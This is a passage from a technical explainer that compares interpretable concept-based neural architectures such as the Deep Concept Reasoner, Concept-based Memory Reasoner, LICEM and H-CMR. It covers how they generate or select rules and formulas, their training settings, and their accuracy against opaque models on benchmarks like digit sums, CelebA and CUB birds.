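|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | Positive |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Positive |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Irrelevant |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | Irrelevant |

With β at 0.1 or 1, the rule includes "red" because it is typical of apples, and the green apple scores 0. With β at 4 or more, the rule omits "red", so it is true of all ten apples. The change happens at β = 2. In a real model, the selector can also assign the green apple to a second rule for green apples.

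Something similar happens if the tenth apple is red but the encoder fails to detect this. Debot and colleagues suggest a larger β when some concepts are hard to predict, so that unreliable ones become irrelevant more easily. But they also warn that if the regulariser dominates, the model may learn rules that in practice it can use only for positive predictions, with none that evaluate to false when it needs to make a negative one.

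### Rulebook sizes and selector resets

These are the settings that Debot and colleagues used. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| Task | Concepts | Labels | Rules per label, at most | β | Selector reset every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 20 | 19 | 20 | 0.1 | 40 epochs |
| The same without the concepts for 0 and 1 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 0.1 | 40 epochs |
| Coloured digit, odd or even | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 40 epochs |
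| Restaurant reviews | 12 | 2 | 15 | 4 | 10 epochs |
| Bird species | 112 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 25 epochs |
| Celebrity faces | 37 | 3 | 5 | 30 | 35 epochs |

The rule counts are upper limits, since two embeddings can decode to the same rule. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, more than for any other sum, so 20 rules are more than enough for the digits. Nobody knows how many rules the model needs for faces or birds.

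Accuracy doesn't help much in choosing the number of rules, since Debot and colleagues got similar accuracy when they varied it on the restaurant reviews. They chose the rulebook size, the size of the rule embeddings and β by validation accuracy (or training accuracy, where they had no validation set) and by looking at the learned rules. As with τ in the Deep Concept Reasoner, someone has to recognise a good rule, so when these rulebooks look sensible, it is partly because of the people who picked the settings.

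β follows no simple pattern in the table. It is lowest for the digit sums, where the encoder gets more than 99% of the concept values right, and highest for the faces, where the encoder gets about 87% right and the concepts are incomplete. That fits the advice about unreliable concepts, but β is only 3 for the birds, whose concepts are about as hard to predict as those for the faces.

Each bird species accounts for about 0.5% of the photos, so a model could do well on the training objective by always answering no. To correct for this imbalance, Debot and colleagues also multiplied the loss for negative examples by 0.005.

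During training, each rule receives feedback in proportion to the weight that the selector gives it. If the selector happens to favour two rules in the first few epochs, the others receive almost no feedback, stay close to their random starting point and never become worth selecting. Debot and colleagues therefore reinitialise the selector several times during training, to encourage exploration and make it easier to escape an early preference for a few rules. The learned rules stay in place, and the new selector starts by spreading its weight over all of them. They reset the selector twice in 100 epochs of training on the faces and about 30 times in 300 epochs on the reviews.

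### What the selector gets to see

In most of the experiments, one network turns the input into an internal vector. Both the concept encoder and the selector work from that vector, so the selector has access to everything in the photo that the vector preserves. Concept interventions are easier to follow than in the Deep Concept Reasoner, because correcting a concept value changes the rules' scores but not the selector's weights. If a person changes "square" from 0 to 1 in the apple example, "red and not square" becomes false, the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and the label's score falls from 0.8 to 0.

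For the digit sums, Debot and colleagues gave the selector only the concept values. This worked well because the 20 digit concepts contain everything needed to compute the sum. If the concept values are hard (0 or 1), this restriction also closes the side channel, because two inputs with identical concept values get the same rule weights and the same label.

Whether the selector needs the internal vector depends on whether the concepts are complete. If a courgette and a banana have the same concepts, a selector that receives only the concepts can't separate them, and the model is no more accurate than an ordinary bottleneck. When Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for 0 and 1 from the digit task, they gave the selector the internal vector again. Without those concepts, no rule for 1 + 3 = 4 can name both digits. The model instead learns the rule "there is a 3, and no other digit from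 2 to 9", and the selector has to recognise from the images whether the missing digit is a 1 or a 0.

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor model that predicts some concepts from others by rules. Its selector receives both those other concepts and a vector computed from the input. Correcting a concept can change both which rule applies and whether that rule is true.

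Even when the concepts are complete, the model may rely on the selector more than it needs to. Debot and Marra tested the 2024 model on digit sums and compared its normal predictions with those it makes when the choice of rule no longer depends on the input. A rulebook of the right size can express all of addition, so the model should not have needed the selector, but it was accurate only when it depended on it. They traced this to the way the model learns its rules, and after they changed that component, the model was nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence from the selector.

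## What else can be generated besides a single logic rule?

A conjunction can't be used to weigh evidence. "Good food and good service" is false for a restaurant with superb food and a slow waiter, and also for one where both are terrible. Since 2023, researchers have kept the two reasoners' basic design, in which a neural network writes or picks an expression and a fixed procedure runs it on the concept values. They have changed the kind of expression, and some have also changed what it computes.

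### A linear equation for each text

*Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rule with a weighted sum of concepts. Its model, LICEM, classifies texts such as drug reviews and generates new weights for each one. In the paper's example, a reviewer reports side effects but adds that most other medications cause them too. An ordinary concept bottleneck with a linear label predictor gives "side effects" the same negative weight in every review, so it rates this one as negative. LICEM gives "side effects" a small weight in this review.

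It works like this:

1. A pretrained language model turns the text into a vector.
2. A concept embedding layer computes an embedding and a concept value for each concept.
3. A small network takes the embedding of one concept and outputs that concept's weight for each label.
4. Another network takes all the embeddings and outputs a bias for each label, which is a number added to the sum whatever the concept values are.
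5. The label's score is sigmoid( sum over concepts of weight × concept value + bias ). If exactly one label can be true, a softmax replaces the sigmoid.

With invented numbers and no bias, the two models would treat the review as follows.

| | Concept value | Fixed weight | Weight generated for this review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "effective" | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| "side effects" | 0.8 | −2.5 | −0.3 |
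| Weighted sum | | −0.65 | 1.56 |
| Score for "positive review" | | 0.34 | 0.83 |

The model shows a person the products of weight and value, here 1.8 for "effective" and −0.24 for "side effects", as a bar chart.

An absent concept contributes nothing to this sum because its value is 0. A logic rule can use "not round" as evidence, but LICEM can treat an absence as evidence for a label only through the bias. The bias is harder to interpret than the weights because it comes from all the embeddings at once and belongs to no named concept. A large enough bias could determine the label by itself, so the training objective penalises large biases. It also penalises large weights, which pushes many of them towards zero and shortens the equation.

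The first version of this work, *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024), included a rule model as well as a linear one. In both, a network computes each concept's contribution, and an operation that ignores the order of the concepts combines the contributions. The linear model adds up products of weight and value, while the rule model joins filtered literals with "and", which makes it the Deep Concept Reasoner applied to text. De Santis and colleagues also proposed copying a generated rule, such as "good food and good service", into a language model's prompt with an instruction to follow it. The rule constrains the output less strictly this way, because no logical procedure makes the language model follow it.

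Both versions can be trained without human concept labels. The researchers prompt the language model to detect whether each concept is present in the text and use its outputs as the concept values. Training then minimises only the error on the task label, so nothing in the objective ties a concept's embedding to that concept's meaning, although the weights still come from the embeddings. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis) presents a related model that also uses a linear combination specific to each input, over concepts it discovers without supervision.

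Nobody can list LICEM's equations in advance. The number of possible conjunctions is at least finite, whereas a weight can be any real number.

### Rules about several things at once

The concepts so far each describe a single input, such as one fruit or one review, but some predictions depend on relations between inputs. For example, Abe is Bart's grandparent if Abe is a parent of someone who is a parent of Bart, so the useful concept, "is a parent of", applies to pairs of people. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) extends concept models to such cases.

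Their model gives an embedding and a value to each statement about particular people, such as "Abe is a parent of Homer". A template lists the statements that bear on a label. For "Abe is a grandparent of Bart", the template contains "Abe is a parent of u" and "u is a parent of Bart". The model substitutes every known person for u, runs a label predictor on each pair of statements and keeps the highest score. The label predictor can be an opaque network, a weighted sum or a Deep Concept Reasoner.

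Suppose the Deep Concept Reasoner writes "Abe is a parent of u and u is a parent of Bart" each time. With invented values and the minimum version of "and", the calculation is:

| u | Abe is a parent of u | u is a parent of Bart | Score (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Homer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bart | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lisa | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The highest score is 0.90, so Abe is very likely Bart's grandparent. Taking the maximum corresponds to "there exists", since the label is true if someone is both Abe's child and Bart's parent.

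That reading depends on the same rule applying to every u. The Deep Concept Reasoner can write a different rule for each row. If it wrote a more permissive one for Lisa, that row alone could make the label true, and the result would mean only that some person satisfied the rule written for that person.

The model can run for several rounds, using statements it has already predicted to predict others. For example, a second template could derive "Abe is a grandparent of Bart" from "Abe is a grandparent of Lisa" and "Lisa is a sister of Bart". The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of unnamed people in a template. With 1,000 people, a template with one unnamed person has 1,000 cases for each pair, and one with two unnamed people has a million.

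Templates make the rules easier to list. Two statements with three possible roles each allow only nine conjunctions, which anyone can read beforehand. But in the formal setup by Barbiero and colleagues, the network does not have to find the template itself. Training takes as input which statements depend on which, and the network fills in that pattern.

### One model with a rule writer and a rulebook

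The Unified Concept Reasoner, by Debot and Marra, combines the Deep Concept Reasoner and the Concept-based Memory Reasoner in one model with two heads, which predict the label from the same input in different ways.

A network turns the input into a rule embedding, and a decoder turns this into a conjunction. That is the local head, and it is the variant of the Deep Concept Reasoner that multiplies conditions and chooses among three roles. The global head compares the same embedding with the rule embeddings in a learned rulebook and favours the closest:

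- similarity = 1 / (1 + squared distance between the two embeddings)
- selector weight of a rule = exp(α × its similarity), divided by the sum of this quantity over all rules

If the squared distances to two rules are 0.5 and 4, the similarities are 0.67 and 0.2. With α = 10, the closer rule gets a weight of 0.99. The constant α has to be fairly large because similarities only range from 0 to 1. With α = 1 and 20 rules, even a perfect match would get a weight of at most about 0.13.

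Training also penalises the squared distance between the generated embedding and the embeddings in the rulebook, weighted by the selector. This pulls the rules that the local head writes towards a small shared set. A person controls these rules by setting the size of the rulebook, which is easier to understand than the Deep Concept Reasoner's constant τ. The selector is now a distance calculation instead of a separate network, so training doesn't need the repeated selector resets of the Concept-based Memory Reasoner.

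Comparing the two heads also shows whether the rulebook is big enough. On the digit sums, with two rules per label, the local head got 99.9% of the training examples right and the global head only 13.3%. Two rules can't cover even the sum 3, which can be made from four pairs of digits. With 20 rules, the global head reached 98.0%. Someone tuning this model can look for a small gap between the heads without knowing beforehand what a good rule looks like, whereas choosing the Deep Concept Reasoner's settings requires that knowledge.

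The rulebook lists only the global head's rules. With 20 rules, the two heads used the same rule in 98.9% of cases where the label was true, but in only 74.2% of cases where it was false. So if someone reads the rulebook and then deploys the local head for its higher accuracy, the model will often reject inputs for reasons that aren't in the rulebook. Debot and Marra tested the model only on digit sums, so nobody knows how often the heads agree on tasks that no short rulebook fits.

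### Concepts that come from rules themselves

None of these designs explains the concept values themselves. A person can see that the model predicted "press the brakes" because of "danger in front", but not why it detected danger. The Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), by Debot and colleagues, also uses rules to predict concepts, so "danger in front" might follow from "pedestrian present".

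Each concept has its own small rulebook, which defines it in terms of other concepts. These definitions can't be circular, because the model couldn't compute "danger" from "pedestrian" if it also needed "danger" to compute "pedestrian". To prevent this, the model learns a numerical priority for each concept, and a concept's rules can use only concepts with a higher priority. Each step in a chain of definitions therefore leads to a higher priority, so the chain can't return to its start. Training adjusts the priorities along with the rules, so nobody has to specify which concepts depend on which.

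Some concepts end up with no conditions in any of their rules. These are the source concepts, and an ordinary neural encoder predicts them straight from the input. The encoder also outputs a single embedding with other information about the input. The model then works through the remaining concepts in order:

1. A selector network for the concept takes the values of the concepts that its rules mention, plus the embedding, and outputs a weight for each rule.
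2. The model evaluates the rules on those concept values and averages the results by weight.
3. It rounds the result to 0 or 1 before any other rule uses it.

Suppose the rulebook for "danger in front" has two rules, "pedestrian present" and "obstacle on the road", with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If there is a pedestrian but no obstacle, the result is 0.9, which rounds to 1, so the danger counts as certain in the rules for "press the brakes". Rounding limits leakage between levels, but it also discards uncertainty, so a result of 0.51 has the same effect on the next level as one of 0.99.

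The set of rules is finite, so a person can read all of them in advance. The chain of reasons gets longer but still starts from source concepts that an opaque network predicts. The model also has more side channels, because the embedding helps to choose a rule at every level. Debot and colleagues prove that with two rules per concept, the model can imitate any yes-or-no classifier, for the concepts as well as the label. They stress that the learned graph describes how the model reasons and isn't meant to recover causes in the world.

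### A rule that doesn't decide the label

*CLMN* (October 2025) applies polarity and relevance networks to language models that rate restaurant reviews. It resembles the Deep Concept Reasoner but uses its rules for a different purpose.

The language model encodes a review as a vector of text features, and a concept layer computes embeddings for concepts such as food, service and noise. The polarity and relevance networks use the concept embeddings to compute a rule score for each label. In a separate branch that doesn't use the rule score, a neural layer merges the text features with the concept embeddings, and a linear layer turns the result into the final label.

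The rule formula published in *CLMN* also differs from the Deep Concept Reasoner's because it leaves out the concept value. For each concept, it takes the larger of 1 − polarity and relevance, and the rule score is the smallest of these numbers over all concepts. The concept value can affect this score only indirectly, by changing the embedding that the two networks receive. The Deep Concept Reasoner compares the polarity with the concept value, so its rule can fail when the concept is missing from the input.

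So the rules produce a second label, while the text features and concept embeddings together determine the final one. With the language model BERT as the encoder, the final labels were right for 69.3% of reviews and the rules for 65.4%, so the two differ on at least 3.9% of reviews. With RoBERTa, they differ on at least 6.9%. In an ablation without the part of the training objective that trains the rules, rule accuracy fell to 19.6% while final accuracy stayed at 69.6%, which confirms that the final label doesn't need the rules.

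This makes *CLMN* an explanation module attached to an opaque classifier. Its rules might still be useful, but their agreement with the label shows only that two branches of the network produced the same answer.

### Formulas of a form the user chooses

The designs above each fix one kind of expression. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set both the kind and the number of expressions.

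The model represents each expression as a tree whose leaves are concepts and numbers and whose inner nodes are operators, such as "+" or "sin". For example, the formula 8 × sin(angle) + 10 has six nodes: two numbers, one concept and three operators. The model learns a fixed set of trees, called experts, and a selector network chooses one for each input. The probability model is the same as in the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, but with an arbitrary formula in place of the logic rule. At test time the model runs only the chosen expert, so the label comes from one readable formula rather than an average of several.

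A conjunction with many conditions is fragile, because one wrong concept value makes it false. If a rule names all 112 concepts of the bird photographs and the encoder gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, all of them are right only about 32% of the time. At 95% accuracy per concept, this falls to 0.3%. A weighted sum changes only a little when one concept is wrong. In tests by De Santis and colleagues, both logic-based reasoners failed almost completely on tasks with more than 100 concepts.

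They built two versions. The linear one learns several sets of weights and picks one for each input, so it chooses from a short list of equations, whereas LICEM can generate an unlimited number. They compared the weights that link "brown underparts" to a seabird called the crested auklet. LICEM's weights spread continuously around zero, while the linear version with two experts (sets of weights) had only two values.

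The symbolic version finds the form of the formula too, in three stages:

1. The concept encoder, the selector and a few small neural networks, which stand in for the experts, train together. This divides the data into groups, one for each expert.
2. A search program called PySR looks for a formula that fits each group, using only operators that the user allows. It keeps large populations of candidate formulas and improves them by an evolutionary process, favouring those that are both accurate and short.
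3. The formulas replace the small networks, and training adjusts their numbers together with the encoder and the selector.

Because the search is separate, a user can change the list of operators and rerun the search without retraining the encoder or the selector. De Santis and colleagues did this for a model that predicts a pendulum's horizontal position from an image.

| Allowed operators | Average error | Nodes in the formulas |
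|---|---|---|
| +, − | 3.80 | 3 |
| +, −, × | 2.12 | 19 |
| The full list, including sine | 0.46 | 6 |
| Small neural networks, for comparison | 0.46 | 706 |

Allowing the sine made the formula shorter and more accurate, since the true relationship is a sine. But a bigger vocabulary doesn't always help. On arithmetic word problems, the full list of operations gave an error of 1.36, slightly worse than the 1.29 with only plus, minus and times, and the formulas had 24 nodes in both cases.

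The number of experts is also a compromise. In theory, enough linear experts can approximate any continuous function, because many short straight pieces can follow a curve. But De Santis and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/n) for M linear experts and n concepts. Halving the bound takes 2^(n/2) times as many experts, or twice as many for two concepts and 1,024 times as many for twenty. Their experiments used one to five experts. The model's selector is opaque, like the Concept-based Memory Reasoner's, and they list this as a limitation.

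Their scheme also shows how the earlier designs are related. An ordinary bottleneck with a linear label predictor has one linear expert. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner has a finite set of logical experts. The Deep Concept Reasoner corresponds to an unlimited number of logical experts, and LICEM to an unlimited number of linear ones. With hard concept values, a logical conjunction can also be written as a sum with weights of 1, −1 and 0 and a strict threshold. For example, "yellow and not round" is true exactly when yellow − round equals 1. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, accordingly groups both reasoners with the linear version as "mixtures of linear models".

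### Logic that stays the same, and rules chosen afterwards

Two other recent systems use concepts and logic without generating an expression that computes the label for each input.

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) inserts a layer of logic gates between the concept values and a linear label predictor. Each gate takes two concepts and can become any of the 16 possible logical functions of two inputs, such as "and" or "implies". Training determines the function of each gate, and the gates then stay the same for every input. For example, an arctic fox has either white fur or brown fur, depending on the season. A weighted sum cannot compute this "exactly one of the two" condition, but a single gate can. The fuzzy version is a + b − 2ab, so a white value of 0.9 and a brown value of 0.2 give 0.74.

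The Deep Concept Reasoner handles the same case with two rules, "white and not brown" for one fox and "brown and not white" for another. Vemuri and colleagues tested this kind of label and found that both methods recovered the right logic, LogicCBM with 16 parameters and the Deep Concept Reasoner with 180. LogicCBM's gates are fixed, so it can't pass extra information through the choice of a rule, but it also can't make up for missing concepts and would confuse the courgette with the banana. Its gates are also less informative than they appear, because choosing the pairs of concepts at random worked as well as learning them, so the researchers used random pairs.

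*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, which starts from rules written by experts. The rule for a green metallic sweat bee requires a green head and thorax and pollen on the hind legs, and excludes a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. An image classifier predicts the species, separate networks predict the concepts, and FLUENT looks for the supplied rule that best fits these predictions.

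A rule's score accounts for how often each network is wrong. If the network for "fuzzy body" wrongly detects fuzz on 20% of smooth bees, a detection lowers the score of a rule that requires a smooth body but doesn't eliminate the rule. FLUENT multiplies these error rates by how common each concept is, adds up every combination of concepts that would make the rule true, and includes the chance that the classifier would output its label for a bee of the rule's species. It then shows a person the highest-scoring rule, highlighting in the photo the concepts that should be present and showing example images of those that should be absent.

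This selection resembles the Concept-based Memory Reasoner's use of a rulebook, but it happens after the classifier has chosen a label, and no rule computes that label. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process.

### The designs side by side

In the table, "expression" means a rule, equation or formula. When a model chooses from a finite list, a person can read every expression beforehand. But an opaque network still makes the choice, except in FLUENT, which uses a probability calculation.

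| Design | What is new for each input | What computes the label | Can a person list all expressions in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear concept bottleneck | Nothing | One weighted sum per label | Yes |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | A newly written conjunction | That conjunction | No, there are 3^k for k concepts |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | A choice from the rulebook | The chosen conjunctions | Yes |
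| LICEM | New weights and a bias | A weighted sum | No, the weights can be any numbers |
| Relational model with a Deep Concept Reasoner | A conjunction for each way of filling the template | The highest-scoring conjunction | Only if the template is short |
| Unified Concept Reasoner, local head | A newly written conjunction | That conjunction | No |
| Unified Concept Reasoner, global head | A choice of the closest rules in the rulebook | The chosen conjunctions | Yes |
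| H-CMR | A choice of rules for each concept and label | The chosen conjunctions, level by level | Yes |
| *CLMN* | Polarities and relevances | A neural layer on text features and concept embeddings | No, and they don't compute the label |
| Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts | A choice among a few formulas | The chosen formula | Yes |
| LogicCBM | Nothing | Fixed logic gates and a weighted sum | Yes |
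| FLUENT | A choice among expert-written rules | A separate image classifier | Yes, but they don't compute the label |

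## How close does accuracy come to an opaque model?

There are three kinds of opaque model to compare a reasoner with, and the answer depends on the choice.

- An opaque label predictor can work on the concept values alone. It may be a small neural network or XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It gets the same numbers as a readable rule, so it shows how much accuracy the readable rule costs.
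- An opaque label predictor can work on concept embeddings, as in a concept embedding model. It also gets whatever the embeddings carry beyond the concept values.
- A network without concepts goes straight from the input to the label. It shows what it costs to use concepts at all.

When the concept set is incomplete, an opaque label predictor that uses only concept values is a weak baseline, because it can't recover information the concepts leave out. A reasoner can easily be more accurate than this baseline and still be much less accurate than a network without concepts.

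### Gains over readable models in 2023

Barbiero and colleagues compared the Deep Concept Reasoner mostly with models that people can read, such as decision trees and logistic regression, but also with XGBoost. They trained these competitors once on concept values and once on concept embeddings. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

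Three of the tasks were synthetic, with 3,000 examples each. In XOR, the label is the exclusive-or of two concepts. In Trigonometry, the concepts record whether each of three hidden numbers is positive, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero. If those two have different signs, the concepts don't determine the label, so a model given only the signs can't get more than about 75% right. The third was Dot, the task with hidden arrows. The real data were 4,337 molecules and the celebrity faces in the public dataset CelebA.

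The reasoner beat the readable competitors by up to about 25% in ROC AUC. The gains were largest on the Dot and face tasks, where the concept values were deliberately made insufficient.

The face task used the three most frequent attributes in training and the third, fourth and fifth most frequent in testing, with zeros filling the gaps for the competing models. If each attribute has its own slot, the slots for the fourth and fifth attributes hold only zeros during training, so those models never learn to use them. In testing, the first two slots hold zeros instead, which leaves only the third attribute with real values both times. It's no surprise that the readable competitors did little better than guessing. The result shows that the reasoner can handle a change of concepts, but it doesn't measure how well the reasoner classifies faces when the concepts stay the same.

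Some of the advantage also comes from the embeddings rather than the rules, since logistic regression and decision trees improved in most tasks when they received embeddings. The 2023 study did not include a network without concepts, so it does not show how much accuracy the reasoner loses compared with one.

On the digit sums, the Deep Concept Reasoner scored 97.4% without labels for the individual digits. Four systems that receive the rules of addition from a person scored about the same, also without digit labels: 97.2% for DeepProbLog, 97.9% for DeepStochLog, 98.0% for Logic Tensor Networks and 97.7% for Embed2Sym. So learning the rules instead of being given them loses almost no accuracy when the concepts fully determine the label and short conjunctions are the right kind of rule.

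### The 2024 comparison

Debot and colleagues ran a broader test for the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, and theirs does include a network without concepts. They used these datasets:

- Digit sums: the pairs of handwritten digits, with 5,000 more for testing. A second version drops the concepts for 0 and 1.
- Coloured digits: 60,000 training images, each randomly coloured red or green. The labels are "even" and "odd", so the colour is irrelevant.
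- Faces: CelebA, with more than 200,000 photos and 40 annotated attributes. Wavy hair, black hair and male become the labels, and the other 37 attributes are the concepts.
- Reviews: CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews. The concepts record whether food, ambience, service and noise are good, bad or unknown.
- Birds: CUB, the photographs with 112 concepts. Only the first ten of the 200 species serve as labels.

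The table gives averages over three runs. For the birds it shows ROC AUC times 100, so guessing gives 50. For the other datasets it shows the percentage of examples for which a model got every label right. This measure is strict, since the faces have three yes-or-no labels and the digit sums have 19.

| Model | Digit sums | Sums without 0 and 1 | Coloured digits | Faces | Reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
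| Weighted sum of concept values | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.07 | 49.02 | 45.15 | 50.60 |
| Neural network on concept values | 97.41 | 72.51 | 99.42 | 50.29 | 83.70 | 55.83 |
| XGBoost on concept values | 96.73 | 76.54 | 99.44 | 50.39 | 83.80 | 62.97 |
| Concept embedding model | 92.44 | 92.94 | 99.32 | 65.44 | 83.30 | 57.03 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.70 | 92.24 | 98.99 | 35.65 | 67.30 | 50.00 |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | 97.25 | 94.65 | 99.12 | 63.17 | 85.14 | 60.07 |
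| Network without concepts | 83.26 | 83.26 | 99.19 | 65.33 | 88.67 | 64.07 |

On real data, the memory reasoner is less accurate than the network without concepts by 2.2 points on faces, 3.5 on reviews and 4.0 on birds. Three runs aren't enough to be sure of all these gaps. The memory reasoner's standard error is 1.1 points on faces and 1.7 on birds, so the gap on faces could easily be noise and the gap on birds might be. The gap on reviews is real, since both models' standard errors there are below half a point.

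The design was made for cases like the faces, where the 37 concepts don't determine the labels. Even XGBoost can't get past 50% with them. The memory reasoner gets 63.17%, almost as much as the opaque embedding model. If mistakes on the three labels were independent, its score would mean getting each label right about 86% of the time, compared with 87% for the network without concepts.

On the bird data, the memory reasoner, with three rules per species, did slightly worse than XGBoost, which uses a large set of trees and scored 62.97. The comparison is clean because Debot and colleagues gave XGBoost the concept values from the memory reasoner's own encoder. The memory reasoner did worse even though its selector also gets extra information from the photo.

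The zeros for the weighted sum look alarming, but they come from the set-up. Each of the 19 sums had its own yes-or-no output, and no weighted sum can say yes to 0 + 9 and 1 + 8 while saying no to 0 + 8 and 1 + 9. A weighted sum that gave every possible total a score and picked the highest could do addition perfectly. (Give the total s the score 2s × (first digit + second digit) − s², which is largest when s is the right answer.)

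### Why the digit sums flatter concept models

The memory reasoner's apparent 14-point lead over the network without concepts on the digit sums comes mostly from a difference in training data. Concept models get a label for each digit in each image, so they learn to read digits directly. The network without concepts gets only the sum and has to learn what a 7 looks like from 30,000 totals. Its three runs also differed a lot, with a standard error of 8.7 points.

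An opaque neural network on the concept values scored 97.41%, slightly more than the memory reasoner, so the rules can't explain the difference. Models without digit labels can score above 83%, since the 2023 systems got 97% to 98% without them.

The version without the concepts for 0 and 1 is more informative. A model that knew only the hard values of the remaining concepts, and knew them perfectly, could reach at most about 82% accuracy. In 64% of pairs both digits are 2 or more, and it could add them. In 32% one digit is 0 or 1, and it would have to guess which, so it would be right half the time. In the last 4% both digits are 0 or 1, and the best guess, a total of 1, would also be right half the time. The memory reasoner reaches 94.65%, so it must be getting information about the images through the choice of rule.

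### A weak opponent

The comparison depends on how good the opaque network was, and its ROC AUC on the bird data was 64.07, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. The standard network that Koh and colleagues trained in 2020 picked the right species out of 200 for more than four in five photos. Accuracy and ROC AUC are different measures, but a model that accurate would have an ROC AUC far above 64.

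One reason is that Debot and colleagues trained their networks on the output of ResNet18, a small pretrained image network, rather than directly on the photos of faces and birds. For the birds, the network without concepts had just two hidden layers of 100 units. The bird data also had no validation set, so the researchers chose settings by training accuracy.

All the models in the comparison had the same handicap, so the ranking is fair. But a memory reasoner that comes within four points of a weak network might not come within four points of a strong one. A strong network might extract details from the photo that three rules and a selector can't use, or the selector might benefit just as much from better features. The 2024 results are consistent with either possibility.

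### The Deep Concept Reasoner's two reputations

In 2023 the Deep Concept Reasoner was the most accurate readable model on the hardest tasks. In a comparison table a year later, it scored lowest on faces and exactly 50.00 on birds in every run. A model scores 50.00 when it gives every photo the same output, such as 0.

It's tempting to suspect a careless baseline. But four of the people behind the 2024 study, Barbiero among them, had designed the Deep Concept Reasoner in the first place. The set-ups do differ in several ways:

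- The 2024 study used hard concept values instead of soft ones.
- It used the product version of "and", and Barbiero and colleagues had used the minimum.
- It set τ, which controls the length of the rules, to 10. The hyperparameter searches that Debot and colleagues list don't include τ.
- It trained the concept encoder and the rules together. In 2023 the reasoner mostly got ready-made embeddings from a finished concept embedding model. The 2024 description of the reasoner mentions an embedding of the input but no concept embedding module, which it does list for the embedding model.
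- The face task was a different one, with 37 concepts instead of three, and the score was a different one too.

Taking the product of a rule's conditions works badly when there are many concepts. With 37 conditions at 0.95 each, the product is 0.15 and the model answers no. Long rules are almost guaranteed at τ = 10. The average logarithm of the relevance shares is at most −ln(k) for k concepts, or −4.7 for the 112 bird concepts. Subtracting 10 times this average adds at least 47 to every concept's score. A concept then drops out of the rule only if its share is below about 10^−20, so a rule for a bird should contain nearly all 112 concepts.

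Barbiero and colleagues had used an even higher τ, but most of their tasks had only two or three concepts. They warned that rules could get complicated if telling two labels apart took a very large number of concepts, but said this is rare in practice.

Differences in the concepts can't fully explain the gap, because the digit sums had the same 20 concepts in both studies. On that task, the reasoner's accuracy fell from 97.4% without digit labels to 90.70% with them. The stricter scoring and the training may each explain part of the drop. Debot and colleagues did not test the differences one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

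### More than a hundred concepts

The number of concepts also seems to explain why both reasoners failed almost completely in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*. De Santis and colleagues tested them on all 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has no concept annotations, so a vision-language model supplied more than a hundred. The reasoners' error reached nearly 100% on both datasets. Guessing would give 99.5% error on the birds and 90% on CIFAR-10, so the rules were close to useless. Models that use weighted sums were up to 65 percentage points more accurate.

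The results were different with few concepts. De Santis and colleagues reduced the bird concepts to seven kinds of attribute, such as bill shape and wing shape. For a set of 50 animal species, they kept nine of the 85 concepts, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". The rule-based models did well on both reduced sets.

The researchers then trained each model on increasingly large random subsets of the bird and CIFAR-10 concepts. Weighted sums got more accurate as concepts were added, while both reasoners got less accurate. This is strange, because an extra concept adds information and the rule can always ignore it. De Santis and colleagues attribute the drop to the fragility of long conjunctions.

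But their training method probably made the rules more fragile than necessary. They trained every label predictor on the true concept values to limit leakage, whereas in 2024 Debot and colleagues had trained the rules for birds, faces and reviews on the encoder's predictions. Training on true values doesn't discourage rules from using concepts that the encoder predicts unreliably. If every photo of a species has the same annotations, as in the cleaned-up bird data that Koh and colleagues introduced, the best rule in training lists all 112 concepts. The bird encoders in the 2024 study got about 86% of concept values right. At that rate, if errors are independent, all 112 are right in about one in 20 million photos.

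So the near-total failure is partly due to one training recipe. The 2024 results suggest that the better recipe takes the memory reasoner from useless to mediocre on birds, at least for ten species. It is still unclear whether any recipe can make conjunctions competitive with weighted sums when there are a hundred unreliable concepts.

### Taking concepts away

Debot and colleagues also made the face task harder by removing concepts, going from 37 down to one and retraining the models each time. The memory reasoner and the concept embedding model kept high accuracy throughout, but models limited to concept values lost a lot of accuracy.

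If a model recognises black hair, wavy hair and men about as well with one concept as with 37, its accuracy clearly comes from the selector and not from the concepts. A poor choice of concepts therefore does little harm to users who care only about accuracy, but high accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are good.

H-CMR, the hierarchical successor from 2025, behaves the same way. Debot and colleagues varied the number of concepts in the digit sums and found that H-CMR's accuracy on the sums held up, while an ordinary concept bottleneck's dropped. Accuracy also held up for Causal Concept Graph Models, which pass opaque messages between concepts. The test did not include a network without concepts.

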